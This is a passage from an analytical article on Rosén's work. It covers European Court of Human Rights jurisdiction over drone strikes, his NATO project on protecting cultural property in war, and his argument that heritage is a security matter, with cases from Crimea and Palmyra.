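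The Court moved away from his position in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), on the five-day war of August 2008. The majority held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people hit by bombing and shelling during the active fighting, because armies fighting for control of an area in a "context of chaos" do not control it. Russia had jurisdiction once the fighting stopped and it occupied territory, and it also had a duty to investigate deaths that occurred during the fighting.

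The Court distinguished earlier cases in which state agents had shot people abroad by describing those shootings as isolated, specific acts with "an element of proximity". Rosén also uses the word "proximity". A drone crew that follows one man for days and then kills him has carried out a specific act, and the camera was close to him even if the crew was not. But the Court didn't say that a camera is enough. Later in 2021, in *Carter v. Russia*, it found jurisdiction over the poisoning in London of Alexander Litvinenko, whose killers had met him in person.

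The Court came much closer to his conclusion in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025). It held that people harmed by Russia's military attacks across Ukraine after February 2022 were within Russian jurisdiction until Russia ceased to be a party to the convention in September 2022. Active fighting no longer ruled out jurisdiction. The Court reasoned that Russia had planned and carried out the attacks over a long period to take Ukrainian territory, and had thereby assumed some responsibility for the people they affected.

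That reasoning does not depend on how well Russia could see the people it attacked. It fits a long campaign of conquest between two European states better than a single strike in Yemen or Syria by a government that wants no territory there. Rosén was right that the Court could extend the convention to attacks from a distance, but his word "easily" was too strong in 2013 and probably still is. Kowalczewska (2024), in *Legal Aspects of Unmanned Warfare and Military Drone Operations*, noted that the Court had not yet addressed a case about drone warfare, though she thought its earlier rulings did not rule one out.

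German courts have considered a related question, what a state must do when it helps another state's drone operations. Members of the Bin Ali Jaber family, who lost relatives to an American strike in Yemen in 2012, sued Germany because the United States relied on its air base at Ramstein for such operations. Kowalczewska recounts that a court in Münster ruled in 2019 that Germany had to ensure that American use of the base complied with international law, and that the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ruling in 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can owe protection to people abroad, but only where there is a sufficient link to German authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law.

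## What has he done for NATO on cultural property?

Rosén's work for NATO concerns what the law calls "cultural property". The 1954 Hague Convention defines the term as movable or immovable property of great importance to a people's cultural heritage, such as monuments, archaeological sites, works of art and books, together with the buildings that house them. Rosén adopted the term because nearly every member state had already accepted it by treaty. "Cultural heritage" also covers intangible things such as customs.

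In *NATO and Cultural Property*, Rosén (2017) uses "cultural property protection" (CPP) as a label for everything armed forces do to respect, safeguard or otherwise handle culturally important objects and places. CPP is not a legal term, though international law requires some of these activities. The rest are a matter of tactics or strategy. Other military writers use the label more narrowly. *Targeting with Due Regard to Cultural Property*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, uses it to mean activities that minimise damage in an armed conflict. Much of Rosén's later argument depends on the wider meaning, which also covers working out how an enemy might exploit a shrine.

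### The NATO-funded project

Rosén already had a low opinion of how states treat the Hague Convention. He and Østrup had found in their study for DIIS that Danish ministries stopped working on the convention soon after Denmark ratified it in 2003, and that the file containing the core document had disappeared.

In 2014 NATO's member states approved a project called "Best Practices for Cultural Property Protection in NATO-led Military Operations", with Rosén as director. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme (NATO SPS) gave it €110,000, which could pay for workshops but not for salaries or institutional overheads. Rosén had three co-directors: Laurie Rush, a US Army archaeologist at Fort Drum in New York; Hadzim Hodžić, a lieutenant colonel at a peacekeeping training centre in Bosnia-Herzegovina; and Richard Osgood, an archaeologist at the British Ministry of Defence. DIIS and CHAC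 hosted the project.

The team held seven events between October 2014 and December 2016, starting at NATO headquarters in Brussels. Its main workshops were in Sarajevo, Turin and Sanremo, with smaller meetings in Krems on training and in New York on digital maps. Participants came from the International Criminal Court, Interpol, UNESCO, the Italian Carabinieri and the US Defense Intelligence Agency, among others. Besides Rosén's report, the project produced *Cultural Property Protection as a Force Multiplier*, a handbook for soldiers compiled by Rush.

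NATO paid for the project, but the research was independent, and the member states' approval did not commit them to its conclusions. Rosén takes sole responsibility for the views in the 2017 report and says that NATO has not endorsed its content.

### Lessons from Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya

NATO's force in Kosovo arrived in June 1999 without plans for cultural sites. It began dealing with them after outside requests, chiefly from the Serbian Orthodox Church. It later guarded nine sites, and by autumn 2017 was still guarding one, the Decani Monastery. Rosén has since written that disputes over such places are among the top three reasons NATO stays in Kosovo, though he gives no source for the ranking.

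In Afghanistan his team found no guidelines on cultural property from before 2014, when the NATO-led mission was ending. Elena Leoni, an Italian reserve officer and mapping specialist, carried out a pilot survey for the project and identified nine military sites on or beside archaeological remains. Construction had heavily damaged four of the archaeological sites, and the other five had light damage or were at risk.

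There is some evidence that such damage also endangers soldiers. In the NATO Legal Gazette's *Cultural Property Protection* (2017), David Burbridge, a Canadian officer at SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters, cites a study of Afghan villages. The study found that insurgent attacks were 33 per cent above average in the three months after troops damaged a village's cultural site. However, troops are more likely to damage a shrine where fighting is already heavy, so the damage may not explain the whole increase.

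During the 2011 air campaign in Libya, NATO entered a list of cultural sites into its targeting system as places not to strike. The data came from UNESCO and from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which had relied on academics and a heritage organisation, the US Committee of the Blue Shield. NATO's lessons-learned centre praised the result in 2012 but warned that no procedure guaranteed a list for the next war. Rosén found that the centre's study contained no information on whether the list had ever changed a target or a choice of weapon.

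Overall, his project found no significant combat damage to cultural property in NATO-led operations. The harm it found came from building camps and other infrastructure.

### What became of the seven recommendations

In the executive summary of the 2017 report, Rosén made seven recommendations to NATO: issue a directive from its two strategic commands, start work on a standardisation agreement, develop common terminology, add CPP to other policies and doctrine as they came up for revision, finish a map layer of cultural sites, keep talking to outside experts, and consider whether it needed a formal policy. A later chapter lists an eighth, adding CPP to NATO's crisis planning process.

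The clearest result is the directive "Implementing CP Protection in NATO Operations and Missions", which both commands adopted on 1 April 2019. One command runs operations and the other develops doctrine and training. According to Rosén's article *NATO and Cultural Property* (*PRISM*, 2023), the directive covers the law of armed conflict, terrorist financing and strategic communication, and states that cultural property "can be used as a tool of hybrid warfare". The commands had agreed in 2016 to draft a directive, so his recommendation supported work that had already begun, though his workshops had started two years before that agreement.

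The technical recommendations have produced less. NATO added an annex on cultural sites to its standard for military camps in 2016, but there is no sign of the separate agreement that Rosén wanted. Its mapmakers had designed the map layer by 2017, and he expected the remaining costs to be low. But he admitted that collecting and checking the data would be much harder than building the software, and a 2021 NATO report still discussed how to create an information system for cultural property. There has been more progress on terminology, as NATO now has its own definition of cultural property, which according to JAPCC includes all places of worship.

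NATO placed cultural property protection (CPP) under the Human Security Unit in the Secretary General's office, which also deals with the protection of civilians, children in armed conflict, sexual violence and human trafficking. At their Madrid summit in 2022, NATO leaders endorsed a human security approach that includes CPP.

NATO has been slower to produce a formal policy. In 2017 Rosén thought the directive and the standardisation agreement would be enough for the time being. He noted that member states had just passed up the chance to mention cultural property in their 2016 policy on protecting civilians, although NATO later listed that policy among its documents on the subject. By January 2023 the alliance wanted a dedicated policy. NATO (2023) called one "key" in the concept note for a conference at its headquarters on 9 February. Rosén sat on a panel about emerging threats at the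 conference.

CHAC initiated the conference and helped to organise and pay for it. A smaller workshop followed the next day. In *NATO and CPP* (2023), its summary of the workshop, CHAC reassured member states that a policy based on the Hague Convention would create no new obligations because they all belonged to it. Rosén wrote in *PRISM* the same year that one member state had not ratified the convention. The summary also dates the directive to 2017 instead of 2019.

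NATO still had no policy on cultural property in April 2024, when Rosén described a "profound skepticism" among its members. That November the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a separate body of national legislators, published *History and Identity Under Attack*, a report by the Canadian member of parliament Julie Dzerowicz. Dzerowicz (2024) considers protecting heritage a moral, legal and strategic matter for the alliance. The policy was still to come, according to the summary in Fire Risk Heritage's *NATO and the new Threats to Cultural Heritage*.

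NATO has probably not adopted a policy on cultural property since then. Blackwell (2026), in *Russia's Assault on Cultural Heritage Threatens NATO, New Book Warns*, discusses gaps in the alliance's defences and mentions no policy. The book is *A NATO Agenda for Cultural Security*, published in NATO's Science for Peace and Security series in October 2026.

Other people now lead the NATO-supported work on the subject. The book grew out of a workshop in Bassano del Grappa, Italy, in November 2025. The Antiquities Coalition's *NATO SPS Supported Workshop Launches New Initiative* (2026) describes how this American campaign group and the Raphael Lemkin Society of Ukraine brought together 35 specialists from 11 countries. Neither announcement names Rosén, and the two editors Blackwell quotes are Stephen Epstein and Anastasiia Oleksii. Such announcements seldom list every author, so he may have written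 a chapter, and the contributors may cite him. CHAC had planned its own second NATO-funded project for 2020–2021, but it was cancelled because of COVID-19.

### How much did his project change?

In 2017 Rosén called the project "the key driver" of NATO's recent work on cultural property, apart from the work of the alliance's civil-military cooperation centre. In 2023 he wrote that the project had "propelled" NATO's attention beyond the law of armed conflict.

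Burbridge traces the recent developments further back, to the 2012 study of Libya, which prompted discussions among NATO staff. Those discussions led to Rosén's project and to new interest among the alliance's environmental specialists. Burbridge writes that SHAPE's civil-military division had informal responsibility for CPP from 2014. Rosén dates the division's contact point to spring 2015 and says it was partly meant to anchor the processes his project had begun. If Burbridge is right about the date, NATO was already organising its work on CPP when the project had barely started.

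NATO's choice of words is the best independent evidence of Rosén's influence. *Cultural Property Protection (CPP)* (2019), a factsheet from NATO's Human Security Unit, describes CPP as a "descriptive label" for a range of practices, only some of them obligatory under international law. Rosén used almost exactly the same wording in 2017. The English sentence also contains "og", the Danish and Norwegian word for "and", which may point to a Scandinavian author or may just be a typing error. The factsheet came out in April 2019, the same month that the unit and CHAC held a conference at NATO headquarters that took its title from the subtitle of Rosén's report.

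He clearly shaped how NATO's staff describe cultural property. It is much harder to tell whether he changed what NATO's forces do, partly because NATO has not fought another air campaign like the one in Libya.

### From legal protection to security

The 2017 report already covered more than legal questions. Rosén argued that several trends had made cultural property more important in war: new international norms, identity politics, cross-border conflicts, fighting in cities, hybrid warfare and a growing market for looted antiquities. Armed groups attack famous buildings because people care about them, with little regard for the buildings' legal status.

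He later called this connection the "heritage-security nexus". If shared places help hold a community together, an adversary can use them to divide it. In *PRISM* he credits the term to "scholars", but his note cites only his own introduction to *The Preservation of Art and Culture in Times of War*, the 2022 collection he co-edited. Others also use the term, for example in the chapter *Combating Illicit Trade in Cultural Objects to Defend Peace and Security*.

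One part of the argument, that looted antiquities finance terrorism, has weakened since 2017. Rosén reported then that estimates of the Islamic State's income from antiquities had ranged from "several million dollars" in total to more than $100 million a year. He considered the link established but the sums uncertain. By 2023, participants at CHAC's workshop saw no convincing evidence that looting financed terrorism on a large scale, and no reason to include it in NATO's counter-terrorism programmes. That September, Rosén's *PRISM* article still listed the antiquities market among the trends.

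In *NATO and Cultural Property*, a report he had begun for the cancelled project, Rosén (2022) applies the idea to hybrid threats, NATO's term for hostile activity that combines conventional and irregular methods, often below the threshold of open war. He reasons that people value certain places as part of their identity, so an attack on one, or a false claim to it, can provoke strong feelings far away. A hostile state can combine such attacks or claims with cyberattacks and disinformation to frighten or divide a population. In the *PRISM* version, he concludes that the Human Security Unit is the wrong unit to handle the subject, which needs intelligence officers.

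His main illustration is a hypothetical based on the Notre-Dame fire, which broke out during the dinner at the April 2019 conference. The participants at first wrongly thought that jihadists had started it. Rosén asks what would have happened if a group with links to a foreign military power had set the fire while others spread false news and violated European airspace. The worldwide reaction to the real fire shows how much feeling a building can arouse, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could direct that feeling towards a chosen result. Rosén himself calls the effects of using heritage in this way "unpredictable".

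### Crimea and the church in Paris

Crimea is his strongest case. After Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, the new authorities there passed a law declaring its museum objects and monuments Russian property. Russia also put more than 220 sites on its own heritage list. According to a 2021 UNESCO document that Rosén cites, Russia had appropriated 4,095 monuments under state protection. He also describes how a "restoration" of the Khan's Palace at Bakhchysarai, a centre of Crimean Tatar history, did more harm than good.

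The appropriation is therefore well documented, although 4,095 is the number of monuments taken over, not the number damaged. Rosén's account of the motive is also plausible. He thinks Russia wanted to make Crimea's past look Russian and to avoid having Ukrainian sites scattered across territory it meant to keep, as Serbian sites are in Kosovo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Culture Under Fire* likewise reports that experts think Russia attacks heritage in occupied Ukraine to make annexation permanent. But Rosén cites no surveys or other research showing that the takeover changed what people in Crimea believe or made the occupation easier to maintain.

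Crimea also fits the hybrid label less well than Rosén suggests. He writes that the aim of such actions is never to conquer territory physically, but soldiers had already taken Crimea, and the cultural measures helped to consolidate the conquest. The Hague Convention requires states to prevent the misappropriation of cultural property, so an officer who knew only the law would still have had good reason to record what Russia was doing.

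The other example is much weaker. In 2016 Russia opened an Orthodox cathedral and cultural centre about 700 metres from the Eiffel Tower. In *PRISM* Rosén writes that "only a naïve person" could think it an innocent investment in church life, and he repeats the point in *Putin's Upper Hand* (2024). His only source there is an *Economist* article whose headline says the church "boosts Russian soft power".

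Many governments seek soft power, or influence through attraction, by paying for cultural centres abroad. To show that the cathedral was part of a hybrid campaign, Rosén would need evidence that Russia used it covertly, or at least that it served a hostile plan. He offers only its timing, two years after the annexation of Crimea, and its prominent site. These are reasons to be suspicious, but they don't make the charitable view naive.

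### "Cultural domain warfare"

In the 2024 article, published in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, Rosén widened the argument by contrasting two ideas of heritage. He writes that European and North American governments treat heritage as something authentic and apolitical that they should preserve, while Russia treats it as a political tool for securing the state's future. He traces the Russian view to the Soviet Union of the 1920s.

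Most of his evidence comes from official strategies. Russian national security documents have mentioned cultural heritage since 1997, and the 2021 version gives it much more space. The 2022 American strategy does not mention culture. Among the Western national strategies he compares, only Poland's 2020 strategy has a section on protecting heritage in war or crisis.

The contrast is real, but it is a poor measure of what governments do. Rosén himself reported in 2017 that the US Defense Intelligence Agency kept a database of more than 100,000 places, partly to avoid damaging cultural sites. Daniel Shultz and Christopher Jasparro had also warned about Russia's use of heritage in information warfare and made recommendations to NATO, in a brief that accompanied the Antiquities Coalition's *Think Tank Warns Russia Is Successfully Weaponizing History and Cultural Heritage* (2022). Rosén complains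 that Western scholars condemn the Russian view without trying to understand it. He names three collections from 2022 as examples, including his own.

Rosén posted the article on CHAC's blog on 29 April 2024, and it appears to have still been the newest post there in November 2025. It is also his latest known publication on heritage, although he was speaking about the Hague Convention as recently as May 2026.

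### The dark side of protection

Rosén himself has raised a serious objection to treating heritage as a security matter. In a passage on the "dark side" of CPP in the 2017 report, he suggests that international concern may encourage the destruction it is meant to prevent. An armed group that wants to hurt or provoke the outside world learns from UNESCO and Western governments which buildings they value most. He returned to the problem in a 2020 article, *The dark side of cultural heritage protection*.

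His examples are the Bamiyan Buddhas, which the Taliban destroyed in 2001, the shrines of Timbuktu, which were attacked in 2012, and the ruins of Palmyra, which the Islamic State captured in 2015. For Bamiyan he quotes a former UN official who thought that Western condemnation had made the Taliban's leaders more determined. For Palmyra he relies on unpublished research in which he and Andrea Aasgaard found that the Islamic State's propaganda had not mentioned the ruins before UNESCO and others raised the alarm. This is suggestive, but the group did not yet hold Palmyra and had already filmed its men smashing statues in the Mosul museum, so it might well have blown up the temples without prompting.

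Rosén ended the 2022 report by warning that when NATO talks about protecting cultural property, it "may simply empower" adversaries. His later *PRISM* article is largely a shorter version of that report, but he dropped the warning and ended by calling for more investment and a larger role for intelligence branches.

That larger role could put the people NATO depends on at risk. The Libyan no-strike list existed because academics and heritage organisations were willing to share what they knew. If intelligence officers use the same information to plan influence campaigns, a curator in a war zone may look like an informant. Rosén had described a similar risk to aid workers in Afghanistan. A list of treasured sites is also useful to someone who wants to destroy them, and in 2017 he advised NATO to secure the combined data against misuse.

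Much of what he recommended that year avoids the dilemma, because soldiers can use a map layer or follow a rule about where to build a camp without publicly revealing which monuments matter most. It is harder to see how NATO could publicly declare heritage a "frontier", as Rosén does in both the 2022 report and *PRISM*, without drawing attention to the targets.
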